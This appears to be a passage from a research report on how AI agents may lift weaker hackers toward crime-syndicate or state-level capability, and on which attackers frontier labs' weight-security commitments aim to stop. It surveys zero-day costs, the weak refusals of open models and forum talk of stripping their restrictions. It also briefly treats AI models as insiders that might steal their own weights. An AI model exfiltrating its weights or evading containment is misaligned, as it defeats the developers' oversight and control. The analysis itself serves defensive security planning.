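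Attribution is also getting harder. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an agent-run campaign in Taiwan that took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Tenable groups the campaign with six other incidents, including an automated attempt to extort money from database owners, although the target might suggest espionage. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack. Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable, so investigators will probably blame governments for some crimes and criminals for some espionage.

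Campaigns missing from the public record probably differ from the known ones. GTG-1002's rapid, sustained activity gave it away, so campaigns that use AI for volume are overrepresented in that record. A team that used AI to find one excellent zero-day, and exploited that flaw only twice a year, would leave almost nothing for a company to notice. Public evidence probably understates new abilities more than it understates speed, and it would look much the same even if a few states had already gained such abilities.

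## Does AI move a weak attacker into a stronger class?

Two of the people behind GTG-10007 were undergraduates, yet the group's AI agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In 2024, RAND's experts mostly associated a supply of zero-days like that with states. The supply did not make the group equivalent to a state team, because RAND's classes also differ in money, time, servers, existing access, insiders, physical reach and protection from arrest, and AI provides some of these far better than others.

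| Ingredient | What the stronger classes have | What AI supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Ten security professionals (OC3); 100 people from several professions (OC4) | Much of the technical part, little of the rest |
| Labour | Months or years of those people's work | Most of the technical work, cheaply |
| Money | $1 million (OC3); $10 million (OC4) | None, but the attacker needs less |
| Time | Several months (OC3); a year (OC4) | Faster work, but no shorter waits |
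| Infrastructure | Major attack infrastructure (OC3); interception of communications (OC4) | Software to run servers, not the servers |
| Existing access | Access built up over decades (OC5) | None at the start |
| Insiders | An employee with sensitive access (OC3) | Help with approaching or impersonating people |
| Physical reach | People who can get into buildings (mainly OC4 and OC5) | None |
| Protection from arrest | Legal cover (OC4 and OC5) | None, though perhaps fewer personal traces |

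The evidence is strongest for technical expertise. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning, though they were engineers at an AI company using an unreleased model. Working backwards from a published fix to an attack on the flaw used to require scarce skill in reverse engineering. Anthropic says Mythos Preview did this alone for 8 of 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser, and also built 8 full attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. This is a large change from the 2026 reverse-engineering study, in which chatbots helped novices mainly with algorithms described online.

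Labour has become cheap too. If RAND's "several months" means three, ten professionals work about 4,800 hours, which costs $480,000 at $100 an hour. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, so 4,800 hours is enough for 240 such attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one long attempt at the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an openly published Chinese model. At those prices, 240 attempts would cost between $11,000 and $20,000, up to about twice an OC2 operation's $10,000 budget. But that is the price of attempts, whether or not they succeed, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through.

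Other parts of an attack are hard to automate. An agent can work through the night, but it can't make an employee open a message sooner. Someone still has to rent or hijack the machines that hide where an attack comes from. Using a commercial model can even make arrest more likely, because its provider sees the requests.

### From lone hacker to crime syndicate

The case for a jump to OC3 is that the people in RAND's definition are mostly hackers, and agents now do much of what hackers do. The feasibility scores that Nevo and colleagues collected offer a way to test it. They put each class's chance of success with each of the 38 methods in one of five 20-point bands. Between OC2 and OC3, eleven methods rise by two bands or more:

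| Mostly a software task | Mostly a matter of people or places |
|---|---|
| Finding and using a single zero-day | Bribing staff |
| Gaining more privileges after a break-in | Extorting staff |
| Attacking flaws in the AI software itself | Physical access to sensitive systems |
| Tampering with the AI software a company relies on | Physical access to devices elsewhere |
| Tampering with services or equipment it uses | Planting portable devices |
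| Tampering with code it builds into its own | |

By this rough count, AI could supply about half of what separates a syndicate from a lone professional. The half it can't supply partly reflects RAND's scoring. Nevo and colleagues scored each class by whichever member was best at a given method, and OC3 includes disgruntled employees, who can often walk in.

An attacker doesn't need every method, however. If an agent makes a lone hacker as good as ten professionals at the software tasks, he is as dangerous as a syndicate to any company he can attack entirely through its network, but no more dangerous than before to one whose weak point is a bribable administrator.

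*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents don't have to be expert hackers to be effective, because attackers already accept many failures and another attempt costs almost nothing.

This gives us good reason to expect more crime, but little reason to expect attackers to change class. RAND classifies untargeted attacks on careless victims as OC1, even when experienced hackers carry them out. An amateur whose agent robs fifty careless companies has done a great deal of damage, but the operation is still OC1. He reaches OC3 only if he can succeed against a chosen victim that has defended itself.

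Nobody has publicly documented an amateur using AI to break into a chosen, well-defended target. The low-skilled attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 moved on whenever a victim had installed its updates. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report chose his targets, but nobody knows how well they defended themselves. But OpenAI's newest models took over the hardened Zero Energy range unaided, though with no safeguards and no defenders to evade. Those models are too new for many criminals to have used anything equivalent, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about what an amateur could do with one.

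### What a state has that a syndicate lacks

The same scores show a different pattern one class up, where six methods rise by two bands between OC3 and OC4. AI could plausibly help with two of them: getting many zero-days and finding less secure copies of sensitive data. The other four are wiretapping, getting past physical access controls, placing a job candidate inside the company and exerting leverage over the company as an organisation.

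Nevo and colleagues also identify eight methods that are probably infeasible for all three weaker classes but feasible for states. One, reconstructing a model from its answers, is mainly a software task. Better code doesn't help much with the others, which include armed break-ins, reading signals that leak from hardware, and getting backdoors into widely used products.

States also protect their hackers and can wait longer for results. Most advanced campaigns persist for years before anybody discovers them, according to Nevo and colleagues. A criminal who is noticed has to worry about arrest, while a government hacker working from their own country can usually try again the next day.

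Whether any of this stops a weaker attacker depends on the victim. If a company keeps its weights on machines that the attacker can reach from the internet, a software attack may be enough without a wiretap. Such an attack is less likely to work if the machines are isolated. The experts gave amateurs and lone professionals at most a 20% chance of getting digitally into a network with no outside connection. They gave both syndicates and ordinary state operations 20–40%, and only OC5 operations 60–80%. AI therefore weakens the boundary between syndicates and states most at companies that rely mainly on software defences.

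### Zero-days as something anyone can buy

This account may underrate AI, because zero-days were one of the clearest technical differences between the classes in RAND's 2024 estimates. If a model finds them for a few thousand dollars, an attacker no longer needs rare staff or years of investment to get them.

Some weak attackers can already afford to search for software flaws with AI. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

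At about $20 a run, the budgets of RAND's classes buy very different searches. Suppose that one run in a thousand finds a useful flaw (an invented rate, and a pessimistic one for most software):

| Class | Budget | Runs | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 500 | 39% |
| OC3 | $1 million | 50,000 | Almost certain |

Money still separates the classes, now in place of expertise, but prices fall. An attacker also may not need a zero-day. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned published Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Under RAND's definition, that is an amateur's entire budget, but the Epoch AI researchers who ran the test are not amateurs.

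The broadest review of the field is *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed. The team used AI agents to sift more than 50,000 sources and checked every entry in the resulting timeline themselves. They conclude that AI agents can find and confirm flaws in real software without human help, and that the agents' findings are correct about as often as an expert's. This was true of openly published models by October 2026, when a tool using one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, examined one production codebase and 94.5% of its reports were correct.

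Lbath and colleagues also counted the finders credited in the main public catalogue of software flaws. There were 10,326 different finders between January and October 2026, against 3,987 a year earlier. People or teams with no previous credits received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. This may reflect weak finders becoming capable, but many of the newcomers could be experienced programmers who had never looked for flaws before. The data is also incomplete, since only 43% of the year's records name a finder.

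### What the purchase is worth

A flaw is much less useful to an attacker than a working exploit. The old OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. Mythos Preview also found a serious flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Still, models are quickly getting better at this step. On a set of Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

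The attacker also needs a flaw in software the target uses. A zero-day in a video program doesn't help against a company that doesn't run it. Lbath and colleagues deliberately stop at proof that a flaw is real, so their findings don't cover the rest of the attack chain.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) disputes that cheaper discovery of flaws translates directly into more capable attackers. Most of the exploited flaws that investigators see inside companies aren't necessarily new, and Google counted only 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. If known flaws and stolen passwords already work, an attacker has little reason to use even cheap zero-days. This argument is good for ordinary companies but weaker for a company that guards model weights properly, because it has presumably fixed the known flaws and only new ones remain.

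Public records don't yet show a change in attackers' behaviour. Lbath and colleagues measured the time between a flaw's appearance in the catalogue and the American government listing it as one that attackers use. The median stayed between two and five days every year from 2022 to 2026. However, the 2026 figures cover only flaws published up to mid-July, before GLM 5.3 came out, and zero-days that attackers use quietly wouldn't appear in the data. Lbath and colleagues accept that attackers may not be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways that the catalogues miss.

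Easier discovery also reduces the value of the zero-days that states already hold. By one older estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, half of a state's collection would still be secret after almost twelve years. If AI raised the rate to 50%, half would be rediscovered within a year. In software whose history the researchers could date, flaws at least ten years old and rated high or critical already appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month in late 2026 as in 2025. The gap between states and weak attackers may therefore narrow both because weak attackers find more zero-days and because states lose the ones they had saved.

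Software owners can also use AI to search for flaws, and so far they seem to have gained the most. The number of flaws that vendors and projects recorded in their own products rose 2.8 times in 2026, against 1.6 times for flaws recorded by outside researchers and reward programmes. But by November, maintainers of third-party software had fixed the flaws in only 5% of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent them directly. A weak attacker with a good model will still find many unfixed flaws in software that few people maintain.

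### Who gets the model, and when

Whether a weak attacker can buy these capabilities depends on which models he can get. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before others had a similar model. Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

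Other customers get safeguards. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification scheme that lets Anthropic block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off genuine defenders. Identity checks probably hinder weak attackers more than strong ones, because an amateur would have trouble passing as a security company, while an intelligence service has more practice at setting up fake ones.

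Amateurs therefore tend to end up with openly published models, whose safeguards do little to prevent misuse. AISI says that refusals barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, helped with attack tasks without refusing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2's restrictions could be removed, but this doesn't show that anyone used the model successfully.

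How long an amateur has to wait depends on the measure:

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Delay of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 models | Hacking tasks | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber tests | 6–7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
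| Lbath and colleagues | First expert-level, unaided results on real software | About 14 months at most |

AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks. On simulated networks, which require long, sustained work, it matched one almost seven months older. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

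In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to be widely available in 6 to 12 months. GLM 5.3, released in August, nearly matched it on at least one skill. In a comparison by Anthropic, which Lbath and colleagues report, GLM 5.3 completed browser attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Its maker, Z.ai, had held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, which gave defenders a short head start. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models widely on the hardest exploits, so the delay isn't the same for every model or task.

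In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models can reliably do was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, an attacker whose model is four to seven months behind the best one can hand over tasks between a third and just over half as long as an attacker with the best model can. That is a real handicap in a race against other attackers or against defenders who have the newest model, but not against a company whose defences date from last year.

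States are likely to wait least, because they can train or adapt their own models. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, which is nearly eight times RAND's budget for an entire OC4 operation but less than a tenth of its budget for an OC5 operation, and a government can spread that cost over hundreds of operations. Not every state has trained or adapted a strong model, since the state groups caught using Claude presumably had nothing as good. Restricted access therefore probably favours the strongest states over everyone else, though only for months at a time against attackers who can use the next published model.

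### Which boundaries give way

| Boundary | Is AI eroding it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | Yes, for nearly all attacks through software | High |
| OC2 to OC3, outside hackers | Probably, for technical work against a chosen target | Moderate |
| OC2 to OC3, insiders | Hardly | High |
| OC3 to OC4 | Partly: zero-days and labour, but not state means | Moderate |
| OC4 to OC5 | No sign of it | Low to moderate |

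The boundary between amateurs and lone professionals is the easiest to judge, because an OC2 operation is the work of one capable person, and cheap agents have already completed whole attacks on vulnerable systems without expert prompts. An amateur still needs some infrastructure and must be able to notice when the agent is wrong, but neither requirement seems likely to hold many people back for long.

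Tests give convincing evidence that AI can supply the technical half of OC3 to a weak attacker, but there are no known real-world cases. If investigators find an amateur who used an open model to get into a well-run company of his choosing, confidence should rise a good deal. If such models are widely used for a year and no amateur does this, the obstacle is probably something the tests leave out, such as active defenders.

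The judgement on OC3 and OC4 depends on how far a victim relies on software alone, and could change quickly if cheap zero-days turn out to be enough against well-defended networks. Wiretaps, planted employees and legal cover will stay with states however good the models become. The OC5 entry is the least certain and could be wrong in either direction. The experts Nevo and colleagues consulted agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 operations can do than about the weaker classes, and states keep their best operations secret. An OC4 team with an excellent private model might already have closed part of its expertise gap with OC5 without the public being able to tell.

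## Which attackers do current weight-security commitments aim to stop?

A company that promises to protect its model weights has to decide, at least privately, which attackers it expects to stop. RAND's security levels make that decision explicit, but most commitments in force in late 2026 are vaguer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI sets out its own rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and explains how it meets legal requirements in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires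 large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

| Commitment | Trigger | Attackers in scope | Attackers out of scope | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plan | A model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, untargeted state hacking | States that target Anthropic, about ten groups with state-level resources, sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | None cited; roughly SL3 for outsiders |
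| Anthropic's advice to the whole industry | A model that could replace scarce experts on novel weapons, or automate AI research | Well-resourced teams; for automated research, also top states and any insider | Actors bound by the same safety regime | Roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | "External and internal adversaries" | None named | None |
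| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Models that Californian or EU law covers | Only insiders named | None named | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Set levels of dangerous capability | Those that the RAND level should stop | Stronger attackers, by implication | SL2 for hacking and weapons, SL3 or SL4 for AI research |
| EU code | Models with systemic risk | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and others the company expects | Left to the company | None |
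| California's act | Frontier models of large developers | Internal or external parties | None named | None |

### Anthropic's list of attackers

Anthropic calls the protections in the first row AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it put them in place for Claude Opus 4. The policy at the time required Anthropic to judge whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" and listed which attackers were in and out of scope. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic drops the list but promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so the list is still the best guide to whom they should stop.

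Anthropic's commitment covers organised crime, which RAND places in OC3, and untargeted campaigns by state hackers, which RAND places in OC2. It excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attack chains from zero-days, as well as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic's reason was that testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

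That reasoning works for the main danger ASL-3 addresses, because a government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that coaches beginners. It works less well for a model that is good at hacking, because such models seem to save state teams time and probably let them run more operations. But the four capability thresholds in the 2026 policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. They don't cover hacking, so a model like Mythos Preview doesn't trigger stronger weight security through its hacking ability alone, though Anthropic can protect it better than the policy requires.

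The exclusion of the ten groups is also ambiguous now that AI agents can find zero-days. If it covers only ten particular groups, the commitments still apply to everyone else, including an undergraduate whose agent finds a new flaw. But it could instead cover any group with a certain ability, and then more groups are excluded as AI gives them that ability.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders its security commitments aim to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons advice comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they don't change the risk much.

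This argument has two problems. A thief can publish a stolen model, so a single theft could also give many people an unguarded model. More employees may also become able to steal a model, since an agent that can gain privileges and hide its tracks could help an ordinary employee do what only a sophisticated one could do before. RAND's OC3 includes insiders with sensitive access, so ASL-3 is close to SL3 against outsiders but falls short of it against insiders.

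### What Anthropic advises and what it promises

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons. For its own models of this kind, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, which may be about one RAND level lower.

Anthropic explains the gap as a collective action problem. If one company paused to improve its security while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. In some circumstances, Anthropic will hold itself to something close to the industry standard. It will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic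 risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

For models that automate AI research, Anthropic's advice covers thieves backed by "top-tier states" and again suggests roughly SL4. This doesn't fit RAND's scale well, because a leading state's top-priority operations call for SL5, and a government that knew a company had such a model might well make stealing it a top priority. The mismatch arises partly because Anthropic would set the requirement by the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, so a state inside the regime wouldn't count.

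Anthropic's plan for that threshold includes unconventional research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers". Anthropic commits to trying to achieve this security, but its policy sets no deadline.

### Controls without a named attacker

OpenAI describes its security mainly as a list of controls. For models with "High" capability, it requires several layers of defence, strict access limits, staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits. The *Preparedness Framework* refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001 rather than RAND's security levels. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights and protects them with measures such as approval by more than one person.

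Such controls are hard to judge without knowing whom they are meant to stop. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights stops one dishonest employee but not two who cooperate, and a state is more likely than a criminal to recruit two. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, asks OpenAI to discuss which attackers it plans to withstand and which it doesn't, as Anthropic had done. A company might prefer to publish a list of controls because an auditor can check it more easily than a claim about attackers. It may also not want to tell attackers which of them it considers too strong to stop.

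OpenAI's rules are stricter for "Critical" capability. The 2025 framework requires it to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached Critical capability. By then OpenAI had scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

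Some of those safeguards are aimed at insiders, and OpenAI and Anthropic now count their own models among the possible insiders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI also lists restrictions on models' outside connections under insider threats. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". RAND classifies attackers by people, money and time, so an AI system that steals its own weights doesn't clearly fit any of its classes.

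Google DeepMind, by contrast, recommends RAND security levels, which specify which attackers its security should stop. For a model that gives serious help with cyber attacks, it recommends SL2, which should stop most OC2 operations. Amateurs with agents can probably already match OC2 attackers at software attacks, so this protection would be among the first to fail as such models make hackers stronger.

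### What the laws ask for

The EU code comes closest to making companies name the attackers they aim to stop. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies these attackers, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. A company that expects attacks from states must include them too. OpenAI presents the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the code. The summary describes OpenAI's controls for weights, access and insiders but not this goal, which may be in the full document.

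California's act requires a large developer to publish a description of how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. A company could comply by accurately describing modest security and then maintaining it. Publication still helps outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its commitments.

### Do the commitments expect attackers to improve?

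None of the companies treats its security as finished, but they differ on why it may have to change. Anthropic writes that it can't guarantee it will always meet its own standard against "continually adaptive attackers", and it makes the SL4 recommendation depend on "the capabilities of the strongest and most plausible threat actors". It therefore treats attackers as changing, but doesn't attribute the change to AI in either passage. It comes closest to doing so when it discusses automated AI research, which it thinks could make its other listed threats "develop very quickly", but those threats are weapons and sabotage, not theft.

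OpenAI promises to update its controls "as technologies and threats evolve", which covers AI without mentioning it. Elsewhere, the *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model with Critical hacking ability could lead to catastrophe from "unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". This is the clearest acknowledgement in any of the frameworks that AI could make a lone attacker dangerous to the company that built it. But it appears in the explanation of why the capability is dangerous, and OpenAI's security requirements don't reflect it.

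OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also discusses the danger of AI-assisted hacking separately from the company's own security. OpenAI describes the danger as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or increasing the impact of attacks. These roughly match the ceiling and multiplier readings, respectively. OpenAI writes only that controls "adapt to changing risks and operational needs" in the chapter on its own security.

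Google DeepMind's recommendations treat attackers as fixed, at least on paper, because they use RAND's attacker classes, which depend on numbers of people, time and budgets. The EU code requires a company to consider its models' current and expected capabilities when setting its security goal. The company might then consider how its own model would help a thief, but attackers can also use a competitor's model or an openly published one.

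How often a company reviews its security matters as much as how it words the commitment. OpenAI will reassess the *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once every 12 months, considering "changes in frontier model capabilities" among other factors. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task that models can do reliably grows almost sixfold in a year. It would grow by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.4 in the three to six months between Anthropic's published reports on its models' risks and its protections.

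### RAND's levels for research secrets

Besides weights, developers have techniques worth stealing that make training cheaper or models better. RAND calls these algorithmic insights. Such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and match them to the same five attacker classes. They rename the original levels, which cover weights, WSL1 to WSL5.

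| Level | Main protections |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and ordinary good practice |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, programmes against insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated facilities shielded against leaking signals, government-standard vetting, limits on travel, remote work and communication |

A company needs a suitable security level for its weights before it adds measures to protect insights, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. The two levels can differ, so a company that thinks attackers mainly want its weights might aim for WSL4 and ISL2.

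Insights are harder to guard than weights. A limit on outgoing data can catch somebody copying terabytes, but an insight may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The main defence is to make sure that few people and machines hold a complete one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 methods of theft. Some of the most feasible need no hacking, so AI that improves an amateur's hacking changes less here. (It could still help him to impersonate a colleague or to make sense of what he hears.)

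The framework describes the protection a company would probably need to secure a given insight against a given class of attacker. It doesn't specify which attackers companies should worry about.

A 2026 draft standard for SL5 also uses RAND's classes, so it aims to stop OC5 attackers. A system that met the standard should also stop a weaker attacker whom AI had moved up a class or two. An increase in the number of OC5 operations would be a greater risk to it.

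### What levels have developers reached?

Anthropic has made the most specific public claim, that it has had ASL-3 security in place since May 2025. Its October 2024 plans, which it keeps on its website and describes as non-binding (Anthropic, 2026), give some idea of the measures. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval, and company computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would plant fake weights to expose intruders and search its offices for surveillance equipment. These plans don't establish which attackers the finished system would stop.

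OpenAI reports that it is independently certified under ISO 27001 and audited under SOC 2, two widely used security standards. These audits check that a company manages its security properly and follows its own controls, but they don't translate into a RAND level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already be using the measures in the lower RAND levels, but they base this on an impression rather than an audit.

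No frontier developer seems to have published an independent assessment of which attacker class its weight security would stop. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The company must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. The commentary on OpenAI's framework also criticizes that company for declining to share its security incidents in the past, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's security against its record either.

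## How should the security tiers change under each reading?

RAND's security levels describe which attackers a company should be able to stop, but not how many of them will try. A developer that wants to estimate its risk of losing its weights needs both figures. The expected number of thefts in a year is the number of attempts by each class of attacker, multiplied by that class's success rate and added up over all the classes:

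Expected thefts a year = Σ (attempts by a class × that class's success rate at the developer's current level)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer at SL3 faces 10 attempts a year by OC3 attackers (crime syndicates and insiders), who succeed 2% of the time. It also faces 2 attempts a year by OC4 attackers (ordinary state operations), who succeed 25% of the time. If the ceiling reading is right, AI brings weak attackers up to OC3 level, and OC3 attempts rise to 100 a year. If the multiplier reading is right, state teams work faster, and OC4 attempts rise to 10 a year.

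| Case | Thefts by OC3 attackers | Thefts by OC4 attackers | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 × 2% = 0.2 | 2 × 25% = 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ceiling reading | 100 × 2% = 2 | 2 × 25% = 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Multiplier reading | 10 × 2% = 0.2 | 10 × 25% = 2.5 | 2.7 |

The two totals are almost the same, but different measures reduce them. The next table shows what happens if the developer cuts the success rate of OC3 attackers to 0.2%, or that of OC4 attackers to 5%. The last column covers an increase in both kinds of attempt, since both readings could be true.

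| What the developer does | Ceiling reading | Multiplier reading | Both increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Cuts OC3 success to 0.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Cuts OC4 success to 5% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Does both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A developer gains very little from security spending aimed at the wrong class of attacker. If state teams have become faster, making the developer ten times harder for criminals to rob lowers the total only from 2.7 to 2.5.

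A theft can't be undone, so the chance of at least one matters more than the expected number. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 54% a year before AI, 93% under the ceiling reading and 95% under the multiplier reading. But whatever stopped one state team will probably stop the next, which makes a year with no thefts more likely without changing the expected number.

Thefts also differ in how much harm they do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sum for AI-assisted cybercrime, but multiplies each term by the harm per successful attack. If a theft by a state does three times as much harm as one by criminals, the ceiling case scores 3.5 and the multiplier case 7.7. If a theft by criminals does three times as much harm, perhaps because they are likelier to publish the model, the scores are 6.5 and 3.1. So the assumption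 about who would do more harm with a stolen model can matter more than the choice between the readings.

There are no public figures for this calculation. RAND's feasibility scores cover single methods used against a company with SL1 protection, so they can't be used as the success rate for a whole theft at SL3. The number of attempts is probably even harder to estimate. The human experts who worked with Murray and colleagues disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. A developer can learn something about its own attackers from honeypots, decoy systems that lure intruders, which RAND includes among the SL3 measures. But it would also have to work out who the intruders were, and AI is making that harder.

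### If weak attackers gain most

When weak attackers improve, RAND's list of controls for a level no longer stops the attackers it was written for. A developer can respond by moving its models up a level, say from SL2 to SL3. Alternatively, whoever maintains the lists can move some controls to a lower level so that each list again stops its intended attackers.

RAND uses a 20% rule to assign defences to levels, so re-rating them is fairly mechanical. The next table applies the rule to some of RAND's controls, assuming that agents make amateurs as good as syndicates at software attacks and no better at anything else.

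| Control | Level in 2024 | Level after re-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Installing security updates very frequently | SL3 | SL1 |
| Automatic detection of unusual activity around the weights | SL3 | SL1 |
| Software interfaces that let staff use the weights but make copying hard | SL3 | SL1 |
| Searching the premises for hidden devices | SL3 | SL3 |
| A programme against insider threats | SL3 | SL3 |
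| Allowing only approved programs to run | SL4 | SL4, or SL3 if syndicates gain a state's supply of zero-days |

This is only an exercise, since RAND adjusted its lists with experts and some controls guard against several kinds of attack. It does show why re-rating can be cheaper than moving up a level. A developer that goes from SL2 to SL3 has to adopt every row marked SL3 in the middle column. A developer that stays at a re-rated SL2 adopts only the software controls, which are the ones that amateurs with agents have made necessary. (It may need the insider programme anyway. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2.)

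Re-rating also changes what existing promises mean. Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 for some models. If SL2 means stopping a given set of attackers, the company has to add controls whenever amateurs improve. If it means RAND's 2024 list of controls, the company can keep its promise while its protection gets weaker. Dating the level, as in "SL2 as rated in 2026", would remove the ambiguity.

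More developers would need this protection too. A syndicate of ten professionals has to choose its victims, so a small AI company could reasonably hope that attackers would ignore it, but a hundred amateurs with cheap agents can try every company. Suppose OC3 attackers succeed 30% of the time against a company at SL2. A rise from one attempt in ten years to one attempt a year would raise its expected thefts from 0.03 to 0.3 a year, which is more than the larger company in the example expected from criminals before AI.

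The small company's losses also affect its competitors, because a thief can use a stolen model against them. That is a good reason to set a minimum security level for every developer whose model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Companies are unlikely to establish one by themselves. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's act penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. In a separate report on security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND says such a regime needs institutions able to lead it, clear requirements, compliance checks and enforcement. RAND also treats proportionality as a guiding principle, which matters here because a minimum set for the largest companies could ruin a small one.

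### If state teams gain most

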